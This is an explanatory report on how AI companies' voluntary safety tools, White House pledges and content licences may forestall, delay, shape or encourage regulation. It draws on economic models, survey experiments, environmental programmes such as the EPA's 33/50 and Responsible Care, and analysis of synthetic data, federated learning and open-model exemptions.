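# How AI companies' voluntary safety tools, safety pledges and content licences affect regulation

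## The three kinds of voluntary measure and the rules they meet

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a voluntary measure is a safety tool, pledge or payment that a company adopts although no law clearly requires it. Large developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have adopted many of them since 2023, while legislators and judges were still working out what the law should require. Legislators may decide that a pledge makes a statute unnecessary, or they may use the pledge as a first draft of one. Critics therefore suspect that voluntary measures keep stricter rules from being passed, while defenders see them as trials of future rules.

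A programme is voluntary if firms face no sanction for declining to join, though firms that do join take on its duties, as the legal scholar Inaraja Vera explains from the history of environmental policy in *Voluntary Regulation* (2025). If customers refuse to buy a product without a certain label, the label is compulsory in practice, even if the law doesn't require it.

### Tools, commitments and licences

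A safety tool is software or a technical method that a company offers as protection, such as a content filter, a watermark, a suite of tests or a set of parental controls. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines an example that uses encryption, a 2018 agreement between Google and Mastercard to share encrypted data about shoppers. The companies used private set intersection, which finds the records two databases have in common without exposing the rest of either. This let Google learn whether an online advertisement had led to a purchase in a shop, and Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information. The companies paid for the engineering and gained commercially useful data. Shoppers had no practical way to check the protection, since they would have needed access to both companies' systems. Other tools are easier to inspect because the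 public can test them, as with a public watermark detector.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes, alone or with others and often to a government, and that carries no penalty of its own. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The companies pay for the testing, but it is hard to check whether they have kept the promise. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the firms already tested their models and that the promise left open what the tests would look like and who would run them.

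Outsiders sometimes cannot read the terms of a voluntary measure. In August 2026 the White House met with the leading companies to discuss the review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government was withholding the resulting voluntary framework from the public and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. In September a coalition asked President Trump to release the text, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

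A content licence is a contract in which an AI company pays for permission to use text, images, music or video. CNN signed one with Google in October 2026. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* reports that CNN did not disclose the price, which products would use its journalism, or whether Google may train models on it. Training, which builds a model from a mass of stored text, differs from grounding, in which the system fetches current content to answer a user's question. Meta's three-year deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Under a licence, the AI company bears the cost, and the publisher can check whether the company keeps to the terms and sue if it does not, which nobody can do over a bare pledge. Rival publishers and legislators see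 only what the two parties choose to release.

Content licences are less clearly voluntary than pledges. US courts are deciding whether AI companies need permission to copy content or are covered by fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If the courts rule against the companies, some licences that seemed optional will turn out to have been legally required.

### Who makes the rules

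The US Congress could bind every developer in the country but has passed no comprehensive AI law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will face a Republican president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to a trade group's analysis quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three such laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

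The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law and can act against companies that deceive their customers, which may include those that break a published promise. Courts make rules case by case, especially on copyright. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of news publishers that have sued AI companies or signed deals with them. Some have done both, including the Brazilian newspaper Folha, which settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. Such a settlement ends the dispute without a judgment that other publishers could use.

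The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that vary with the type of system, its risk and the firm's role. Companies may voluntarily sign a code of practice under the Act to show that they meet some of these binding duties. National governments elsewhere write their own rules or collect pledges. China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, while US legislators were still gathering information.

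### The five parts of a regulatory outcome

A regulatory outcome has five parts, and a voluntary measure can change one without changing the others, so asking whether the measure "stopped regulation" is too coarse.

- Whether there is a rule at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left the states free to legislate.
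- When the rule arrives. In the economic model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.
- How strict it is. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law that relies on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that many safety and testing requirements had gone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.
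- Whom it binds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.
- How the authorities enforce it. Inaraja Vera notes that members of voluntary environmental programmes may receive fewer inspections, or more lenient treatment when an inspector does find a violation. The text of the law stays exactly as it was.

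These parts can also move in opposite directions. If an industry publishes a workable testing procedure, legislators have something to copy, so they may pass a law sooner, but it may be milder than the one they would have written unaided.

### Four effects on the rules

Forestalling means that a voluntary measure prevents, delays or weakens a public rule. It usually works by reducing demand for a law, because people who think companies are dealing with a problem press less hard for one. In experiments on environmental policy, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. Occasionally a government expressly exempts participants from future regulation, as Minnesota did in its voluntary programme on farm water pollution.

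A voluntary measure can also supply the text of a rule. Legislators who need a definition of adequate testing may adopt the one companies already use. Turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty is called codification. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said they intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also leaves room for later codification, though it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster considered both that the pledges made that year might guide future regulation and that they might forestall it, in its alert *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*. Ee and O'Brien left the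 same question open in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

A company can also move its conduct outside a rule's reach, so that the rule covers less even though its wording hasn't changed. Many privacy laws apply only to data that identify a person, so a firm that encrypts its data may argue that those laws no longer apply to how it uses the data. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe three ways a firm could avoid or reduce its duties under the EU AI Act: it could arrange its affairs to fall outside the Act's scope, within one of its exemptions, or into a category of system, risk or operator with lighter duties.

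The remaining effect is to raise rivals' costs, as economists call it: a company may accept an expense because it weighs more heavily on competitors. In 2000 the machinery maker John Deere pressed for stricter emissions standards on certain landscaping equipment. It held a patent on technology that would let its own products comply, and its competitors could not easily do the same. An AI developer that already pays for outside audits or a large stock of licensed text could have similar reasons to welcome a rule that made everyone pay. But the cost to small firms is also an argument against state regulation. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told a panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

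Economists and political scientists often use "preempt" to mean forestall, while lawyers use it for federal pre-emption, the doctrine by which US federal law overrides state law. A company's promises cannot pre-empt a state law in the legal sense. In the year to November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws came from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute. A single bill could still involve both forestalling and federal pre-emption if Congress turned a set of voluntary commitments into federal duties and barred the states from going further.

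### Why cause is hard to show

Nobody observes the law that would have passed if a company had not acted. The same gap troubles the simpler question of whether voluntary programmes change what firms do, and researchers there have a formula for it, which Inaraja Vera takes from the scholars Borck and Coglianese:

Effectiveness = (number of participants × average effect per participant) + spillover effects

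Spillover effects are a programme's effects on certain firms outside it. The average effect is the difficult term because it counts only what participants would not have done anyway, which is called additionality. If the companies that signed in 2023 would have tested their models anyway, the promise to test added little, however many signed.

Statistics can help estimate whether a program caused a change when there are enough participants. Researchers compared American farms and estimated that conservation payments caused the change on about 80 percent of farms that reshaped or replanted land, but on only 56 percent of those that reduced tillage. AI regulation offers far fewer cases to compare, with only a handful of frontier developers, one Congress and one European Union, and a legislature cannot repeat a session under different conditions.

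Comparing places can also hide the fact that a pledge made a law less likely, because firms tend to volunteer when a law already threatens. US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although the government did not regulate them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found lower releases in states with proportionally more members of conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. Suppose one state has an 80 percent chance of passing an AI law, and an industry pledge cuts the chance to 60 percent. A second state has a 20 percent chance and no pledge. An observer who sees many such states will find more laws where companies made pledges, and may conclude that pledges encourage legislation, even though each pledge made a law less likely.

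Inaraja Vera points to numerous mandatory rules that came after voluntary ones and infers that any dampening of regulation is not general. These examples rebut the claim that voluntary programmes always block laws, but they don't show whether the laws were later or weaker than they would have been without the voluntary programmes.

Companies also lobby while they adopt voluntary measures, which makes it hard to tell what changed a bill. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Anthropic already had a published framework of tests and safeguards in 2024 when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a letter about a proposed California law. He gave the immaturity of AI testing as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. If a bill is then narrowed, the framework, the letter and other lobbying could each have contributed.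 Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researcher decides who hears about a voluntary measure, but they record what people say they want rather than what a legislature enacts.

Evidence of a company's motive for a voluntary measure is poor evidence of the measure's effect, and vice versa. Industry staff interviewed for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) gave mixed reasons for exceeding the law. Some wanted to be ready for stricter rules, and companies hoped that responsible conduct would get them included in government discussions of regulation. One interviewee saw a reason to hold back, because extra measures taken now might conflict with later rules. Yew and Judge are suspicious of safety tools but do not argue that the tools fail to protect anyone. Encryption, for example, can keep data from both thieves and a regulator. A measure can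 also have the opposite of its intended effect. In a model by Lyon and Maxwell, in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016), a company that restrains itself may head off legislation, but if the legislation passes anyway, the regulator has learned that the company can do more and may demand it.

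## When self-regulation prevents a law: economic models and experiments

Campaigning for a law takes money, time and people willing to organise, so a group has no reason to start if it would spend more on the campaign than it would gain from the law. Maxwell and colleagues built an economic theory of how firms forestall laws on this point. In their model, citizens can spend resources to enter politics and win a rule, but firms can restrain themselves before the citizens decide whether to do so.

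### When a campaign costs more than it would win

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 40. If firms do nothing, citizens campaign, get the law and end up with 100 − 40 = 60. If the firms instead volunteer measures worth 60, a law would add only 40, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 60, the same as if it had campaigned for the law.

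If the law would have cost the firms 90 and the voluntary measures cost them 45, they save 45. Maxwell and colleagues therefore don't treat forestalling a law as a harm in itself. They give conditions under which self-regulation leaves everybody at least as well off, after counting the cost of influencing policy.

In symbols, let B be the value of the law to the public, C the cost of campaigning and V the value of what the firms volunteer. Citizens campaign only if

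B − V > C

so firms that want to avoid the law must offer at least B − C, and they have no reason to offer more. The theory borrows from the economics of competition, where an established company may keep out a newcomer by building so much capacity that the newcomer would lose money. Here the newcomer is the public, and the firms keep it out of politics by making it better off.

Firms must offer more to prevent a law when the public can organise easily. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public. If an existing group with members and staff can campaign for it at a cost of 10, the firms have to offer 90. If the people affected are scattered and organising would cost them 80, an offer of 20 is enough. This is why Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation.

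How much firms must offer also depends on the campaign's chance of success. If the campaign in the example had an 80 percent chance of winning the law, citizens would expect a net gain of 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40 from campaigning against firms that did nothing. The firms could deter them by offering 50, because the expected gain from the law, 0.8 × (100 − 50) = 40, would then only equal the cost of campaigning. At a 40 percent chance, nobody would campaign even if the firms did nothing, so firms have little reason to self-regulate when the legislature rarely passes laws.

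All of this assumes that the public knows what the firms are delivering. If the firms appear to deliver 60 but deliver only 30, citizens still don't campaign, and they get half of what a campaign would have brought them. They would have campaigned had they known, because a law would have added 70. The public also loses half if the firms deliver in full for half the period and then stop. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, have a similar reservation about this line of theory. They argue that self-regulation may save the costs of politics, but that its benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on the firms' efforts being genuine. The public has little information about what AI companies deliver, and even *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to score the signatories on what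 they had done in public.

Penalties would help to close the gap between what firms appear to do and what they actually do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) models a race between AI developers who can either act independently or enter a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions from their peers or an institution for anyone who breaks it. Such agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race modelled. The result supports voluntary commitments backed by sanctions, but most of AI companies' promises to governments have no sanctions.

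The example also treats the firms as one. Suppose instead that ten firms each contribute measures worth 6, for a total of 60. If two drop out, the total falls to 48, a law would add 52, and the citizens campaign. Each firm would prefer that the others take the measures that prevent the law, so an industry with many firms may fail to prevent it even when all of them would gain. A concentrated industry can coordinate more easily, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI development.

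Sometimes a government turns to a voluntary agreement because it cannot pass a law. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) considered schemes in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated such schemes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, they can instead be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. An observer would see a voluntary agreement and no tax in both cases, but in Lyon's case political opposition, rather than the agreement, prevented the tax.

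### Delay, and proof that a rule is affordable

The example considers whether the public campaigns, but not when. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Georgy Egorov and Bard Harstad, includes timing. It models firms, activists who can call a boycott and a regulator who can impose a rule, all of whom can act now or wait to see what the others do. Egorov and Harstad found that this leads to delays.

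Suppose a rule would be worth 20 a year to the public and would cost the regulator 10 to introduce. Waiting three months loses 5 of the benefit, but saves the regulator the 10 if the firm acts voluntarily in that time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the regulator thinks the chance of that is above one half. Three months later the regulator can reach the same conclusion again, unless it no longer thinks the firm is likely to act. The public may therefore go without protection for years, even though each delay was reasonable when the regulator chose it.

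In Egorov and Harstad's model, who gains from self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. If there is no active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and hurts firms. If a regulator is active, firms restrain themselves to avoid public regulation, and they gain while activists lose. By that reasoning, a pledge companies make while a legislature is drafting a bill deserves more suspicion than one made to placate customers. Egorov and Harstad think their model fits the broad difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, where public regulation is more common.

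Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. The economist Vincenzo Denicolò showed how in a signalling model, where a company's costly action reveals what it knows. Suppose a compulsory safety audit would be worth 45 to the public for each firm, but the government doesn't know whether an audit costs 30 or 70. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects a cost of 50 and doesn't require audits. Then a company starts paying for audits voluntarily. A company facing a cost of 70 would be unlikely to do so, so the government concludes that the cost is 30 and makes audits compulsory.

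The company may have wanted this, to raise the costs of a rival that would have to spend 60 on the same audit. The government's inference is also weak, because one company's willingness to pay is poor evidence of what the rest of the industry can afford.

Whether a voluntary measure prevents a law or encourages one should therefore depend on what lawmakers and the public are unsure about. If they doubt that much of the problem remains, the measure gives them a reason not to legislate, but if they doubt that firms can afford to fix the problem, it gives them a reason to pass a law. Legislators considering AI bills have had both doubts, so we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

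### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people want a law less once firms have acted. Their experiments involved members of the public, government officials, and environmental activists recruited through the bird conservation group Audubon. The issues included plastic food packaging and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. Participants rated their support for strict government regulation on a scale from 0 to 100.

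The researchers randomly varied what people learned about the industry's own efforts. The comparison group learned that firms had taken no voluntary action. The other groups learned that either half or all of the firms in the industry had joined a voluntary programme (its breadth), and that the firms' measures were either modest or far-reaching (its depth).

| | Support without voluntary action | All firms, deep measures | All firms, shallow measures | Half of the firms |
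|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | down 20 | down 14 | down 2 to 3 |
| General public | 50 | down 10 to 11 | down 10 to 11 | down 2 to 3 |

The activists initially supported regulation much more strongly than members of the public did, and their support fell further. When the whole industry adopted deep measures, it fell to 49, about the same as the public's support when firms had done nothing. This matters for the theory because activists would have to organise a campaign.

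The number of firms taking part mattered far more than how much each one did. Among the activists, shallow measures by all firms had 70 percent of the effect of deep ones, and the public responded almost the same way to both. Citizens in the model of Maxwell and colleagues would not behave like this. If shallow measures do half as much good as deep ones, shallow action by every firm protects the environment as much as deep action by half of them. Yet the activists' support for regulation fell by 14 points in the first case and by no more than 3 in the second, so participants can't simply have been adding up the protection on offer. They may have thought a law was still needed for the firms that stayed out, since only a law can deal with them. Whatever the reason, an industry that wants to reduce demand for regulation would do better to get a modest promise from every firm than an ambitious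 one from half of them.

Voluntary programmes also swayed the government officials, who help to write and carry out the rules, so a pledge could forestall a law through them even if the public never heard of it. Malhotra and colleagues saw limits to the strategy. An obvious one is that a programme has only a small effect when half the industry ignores it.

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) later found much weaker effects in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using material from real companies, and registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most striking analysis afterwards. In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and all then gave their views on a law that would add a refundable deposit to the price of bottled drinks. The pledges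 had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. Some participants were also told that Coca-Cola supported the law and others that it opposed it; the company has done both in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but didn't make it noticeably better at persuading them either way.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to give voluntary action the best chance of affecting support for regulation. They returned to neonicotinoids, a subject on which few people have firm opinions and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, endorsed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth. All participants read arguments against regulation, so that they wouldn't feel awkward about opposing it. Reading about Walmart raised support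 for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who had read about Walmart were more inclined to think that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with lower support. They also thought Walmart less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with higher support and nearly offset the first belief.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the test of an entire industry taking action and found no effect across all participants. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, compared with 10 or 11 in the original, and the drop was only marginally significant. The repeat compared each person's answers with their own earlier answers, which may have reduced the effect, since people may be reluctant to change an opinion they gave a few minutes before. Still, anyone who relies on the larger figures for a claim about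 AI pledges should know that this replication found little or no effect.

In other cases corporate action has raised support for a law. Dana and Nadler ran two studies on companies that change a contested practice and laws that would require the same change. The American Bar Foundation's project description, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, gives the example of whether McDonald's customers become more willing to ban cages for hens if the company stops selling eggs from caged hens. Dana and Nadler found that such announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe the increase as moderate and particularly found among conservatives. People who distrust government may find a rule easier to accept once a business has shown that it can operate under it, as the government does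 in Denicolò's model.

This result contradicts the findings of Malhotra and colleagues less than it seems to. They asked about laws far stricter than the firms' voluntary measures, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same measures, so both effects could be real. A company that publishes its safety test results might make people more willing to require publication from every developer, but less interested in a licensing system. Voluntary measures would then encourage laws that match them and prevent stricter ones. However, the second experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation poorly, because support rose slightly overall even though the proposed laws included a complete ban on the insecticides.

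Nearly all this evidence concerns imaginary or distant legislation. A Swiss study, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), came closer to an actual decision by using a national referendum on how companies should behave in other countries. Its finding, stated in the title, supports the view that self-regulation can forestall a law. People facing a referendum have a reason to think about the law, and the two sides will already have told them what companies do voluntarily, so this finding is stronger evidence than a result from another hypothetical scenario would be.

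### Fewer inspections under the same law

Researchers can use government inspection records to check whether firms that volunteer get lighter enforcement. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. The EPA wanted to cut releases of seventeen toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. It invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Those firms had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, but nobody could enforce the targets.

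The EPA said that joining would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam suspected that it did, because a regulator who wants volunteers has few other rewards to offer. They counted inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, at 1,257 plants belonging to 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. Enforcement actions range from a notice of violation to criminal charges.

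By 1995, participation in the programme had reduced a plant's probability of being inspected in a given year by an estimated 26 percent. A second method, based on the number of inspections, gave a reduction of 37 percent. The probability of an enforcement action was 44 percent lower. The estimates account for the plants' earlier emissions, so they don't merely reflect inspectors leaving cleaner plants alone. Firms seem to have expected fewer inspections and enforcement actions if they joined. Those that had faced an enforcement action in the two years before the programme were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

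These figures depend on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, average inspections per plant rose by almost the same amount for participants and other firms. But participants were much larger companies, and inspectors were paying more attention to large companies in those years, so Innes and Sam argue that participants' inspections would have risen faster without the programme. The unadjusted share of plants inspected at least once a year fits their argument, falling from 32 to 30 percent among participants and rising from 25 to 28 percent among other firms.

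Whether the public lost from this lighter enforcement depends on how much the programme reduced emissions. Innes and Sam estimate that it cut participants' emissions by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, and that between 70 and 85 percent of the improvement came in the first year. Inspections fell only from the second year onwards. The gains lasted, so a regulator might reasonably have moved its inspectors to dirtier plants. But an earlier study by Khanna and Damon had found a reduction of less than 19 percent, and Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes that were happening over time anyway. If they are right, participants got lighter enforcement even though the programme did little to reduce their emissions.

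The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is a harsher test of self-regulation because the industry ran it without a regulator. The American chemical manufacturers' trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged public trust in the industry. Members had to accept codes of conduct on pollution and safety, but for many years they did not need outside certification. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimated that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

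The same two researchers found in separate work that Responsible Care sharply reduced accidents. Members had their own reason to take the safety codes seriously, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. AI companies might likewise take some promises more seriously than others. A developer loses money if somebody steals its model, so it would want good security even without a pledge. It has less to lose from harms to strangers that nobody can trace back to it.

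### Public opinion on AI rules

No known experiment has tested whether telling people about AI companies' safety pledges changes their support for legislation.

The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. Putting government in charge rather than firms made a difference of only about 3 points. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between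 government and firms, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms.

Ordinary polls suggest much firmer public support for government regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of American adults wanted companies to be required to disclose the results of safety tests. The results differ partly because a poll may ask only whether review should be compulsory, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's participants had to weigh who was in charge against other things they cared about, and safety mattered more to them. Many of them might therefore accept company-led rules if a convincing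 pledge persuaded them that the rules would keep them safe.

Distrust of the companies should make pledges less convincing. In August 2023, a few weeks after the first White House commitments, 82 percent of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In the same poll, 56 percent supported a federal agency for AI and 14 percent did not. The pledges had not satisfied everyone, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether support for an agency would have been higher if the companies had promised nothing.

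One recent result on AI resembles forestalling, in that a milder option reduced support for a stricter one. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when people could choose standards instead. No company had acted, however, and adding an option to a question tends to take some answers away from the others. Still, the result suggests that some people who support drastic measures mainly want some kind of action, and a voluntary programme might satisfy them.

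The environmental results are hard to apply to AI, where the effect could be stronger or weaker. Malhotra and colleagues could simply state how many firms had joined and how much they would do, but people who hear of an AI company's promise will probably also hear from its critics, and may not believe it. Coca-Cola's and Walmart's real publicity had almost no effect, which is probably a better guide to what a single AI company's announcement would do.

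Only about one in eight of the firms that the EPA invited joined the 33/50 programme, and in the experiments, a voluntary programme that left out half an industry barely changed support for regulation. But there are few enough frontier AI developers that a government can bring most of them together. AI pledges may therefore reach the level of participation at which support for regulation fell most, at least if people think of the industry as a few famous American companies and forget about developers elsewhere.

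Depth is harder to judge in AI than in pollution. A reader can grasp a promise to halve emissions, but a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities can't be measured in the same way, and the public hardly distinguished deep measures from shallow ones even when researchers explained the difference. But an AI pledge may also alarm the people it is supposed to reassure, because a company that promises to check whether its model could help someone build a weapon suggests that it might. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, so such pledges could raise demand for a law.

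The experiments also end within minutes, while a bill can take years, and a fall in approval does not necessarily change what a legislature does. If a pledge signed by every developer lowered support for required review by ten points, as in the original experiment on the public, 55 percent of American voters would still want required review. But in the model of Maxwell and colleagues, a law depends on whether somebody thinks a campaign is worth paying for. A pledge could leave the majority in the polls intact but persuade the few hundred people who would have organised that campaign to work on something else.

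## How safety tools change what the law covers

A safety tool can affect regulation by taking a company's conduct outside a law's definitions, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the law. In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu described how programmers had done this to copyright law with file-sharing services such as Napster and KaZaA, which let people copy songs from one another's computers.

Wu distinguished two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. The first is avoidance, where the company leaves the law as it is but makes violations harder to detect or gets the same result through conduct that the law treats more lightly. The second is change, where the company gets the law itself altered, which for Wu mostly meant lobbying. Yew and Judge apply both ideas to AI and argue that technical tools can also change the law. They use the term "anti-regulatory AI" for companies' use of protective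 technologies that also shape oversight.

The paper compares each technique's public justification with its legal effect. A tool may work as claimed and also bring a legal advantage, so showing that it works doesn't refute the paper's argument. Nor does the advantage prove that the tool is a sham.

### Data that fall outside a definition

Synthetic data are artificial data, generated by a simulation or algorithm, that are still useful for analysis. For example, a bank might train a model on its customers' transactions and then use it to generate transactions by people who do not exist. IBM promotes synthetic data as a way to protect sensitive information and reduce bias in AI systems. In 2024 a task force of the US House of Representatives also said that synthetic data benefit privacy because they contain no information on real individuals.

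As with encrypted data, the question is whether synthetic data count as personal data. Privacy duties usually begin when a company collects or processes personal data. Synthetic data arguably describe nobody, and the company has generated them rather than collected them. Yew and Judge quote a textbook that told readers privacy regulations would therefore not apply, and that they would need no additional consent to use the data for new purposes.

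That was too confident, because the bank had to process real customers' records to build its generator, and privacy law can cover that step. A generator may also reproduce an unusual customer's record almost exactly, so that the "synthetic" record is about a real person. The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey said only that it is doubtful that US privacy laws apply to synthetic data.

Synthetic data raise a similar question about authorship in copyright law. The US Copyright Office protects only works with a human author, so a developer that trains on another model's output can argue that nobody owns that output. Adobe promoted its image generator, Firefly, as designed not to infringe copyright, but some of its training images came from Midjourney, a rival generator trained on real-world images. Critics call this practice copyright laundering. Even if nobody owns a model's output,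 copying the original works to train that model may still have infringed copyright.

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay in many places. In Google's definition, which appears in Digital Watch's *Google proposes ‘federated learning’ to address privacy concerns in AI solutions*, mobile phones learn a shared prediction model together while all the training data remain on the phones. A central server sends out a model, each participant adjusts it using its own data, and the server averages the adjusted versions, usually giving more weight to participants with more data. Suppose a hospital with 300 scans sets one of the model's numbers to 0.2 and a hospital with 100 scans sets it to 0.6. The server combines them as

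(300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 0.3

and sends 0.3 back to both for another round. It never receives a scan.

Companies publicly justify such tools on privacy grounds, often with a medical example. Intel describes a project in which healthcare institutions around the world train a model to find the edges of tumours without sharing patient data, and it urged the planners of the European Health Data Space to take note. Yew and Judge think a company that never holds the data could argue that, legally, it hasn't collected or processed them. In the EU that argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can be responsible for processing that it directs even if it never sees the data.

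Whether adopting federated learning counts as avoidance also depends on the law's purpose. If legislators wanted to stop companies from building central stores of personal data, a company that adopts federated learning has done what they wanted. The charge of avoidance has more force when a law depends on somebody looking at the data.

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act set requirements for datasets in Article 10 and provided for direct access to them in Article 64. In its consultation response, Google argued that developers should prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, such as federated learning. It added that some systems using these technologies could not demonstrate compliance with the dataset requirements or provide the access, which made the use of a privacy tool a reason to relax an inspection rule.

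But Google had objected before the tool was used this way. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that the company was urging the EU not to impose mandatory requirements on training data, arguing that they clashed with privacy and copyright law. Google has also said that its privacy tools help with regulation. Google (2022) told the US government that its cloud products made it easier for customers to apply the controls that compliance regimes require. In a white paper on privacy-enhancing technologies, Google asked governments for regulatory clarity and for incentives to use these technologies responsibly.

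Nobody has shown that avoidance of the AI Act is common. Yew and colleagues looked for behaviour that would comply with the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and save the company money. They found little documentation of it so far and relied largely on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. AI companies have reason to seek a category with lighter requirements, because compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, by estimates the paper cites. Fines for breaking the Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, so companies also have reason to avoid breaking it openly.

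### Open models and alignment techniques

Yew and Judge's first example of change is the open model release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that others can run and modify it. Companies say these releases support innovation and shared research, and they do. The releases change what the law covers when legislators exempt open models from a rule. Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve practices it prohibits or are subject to its transparency duties.

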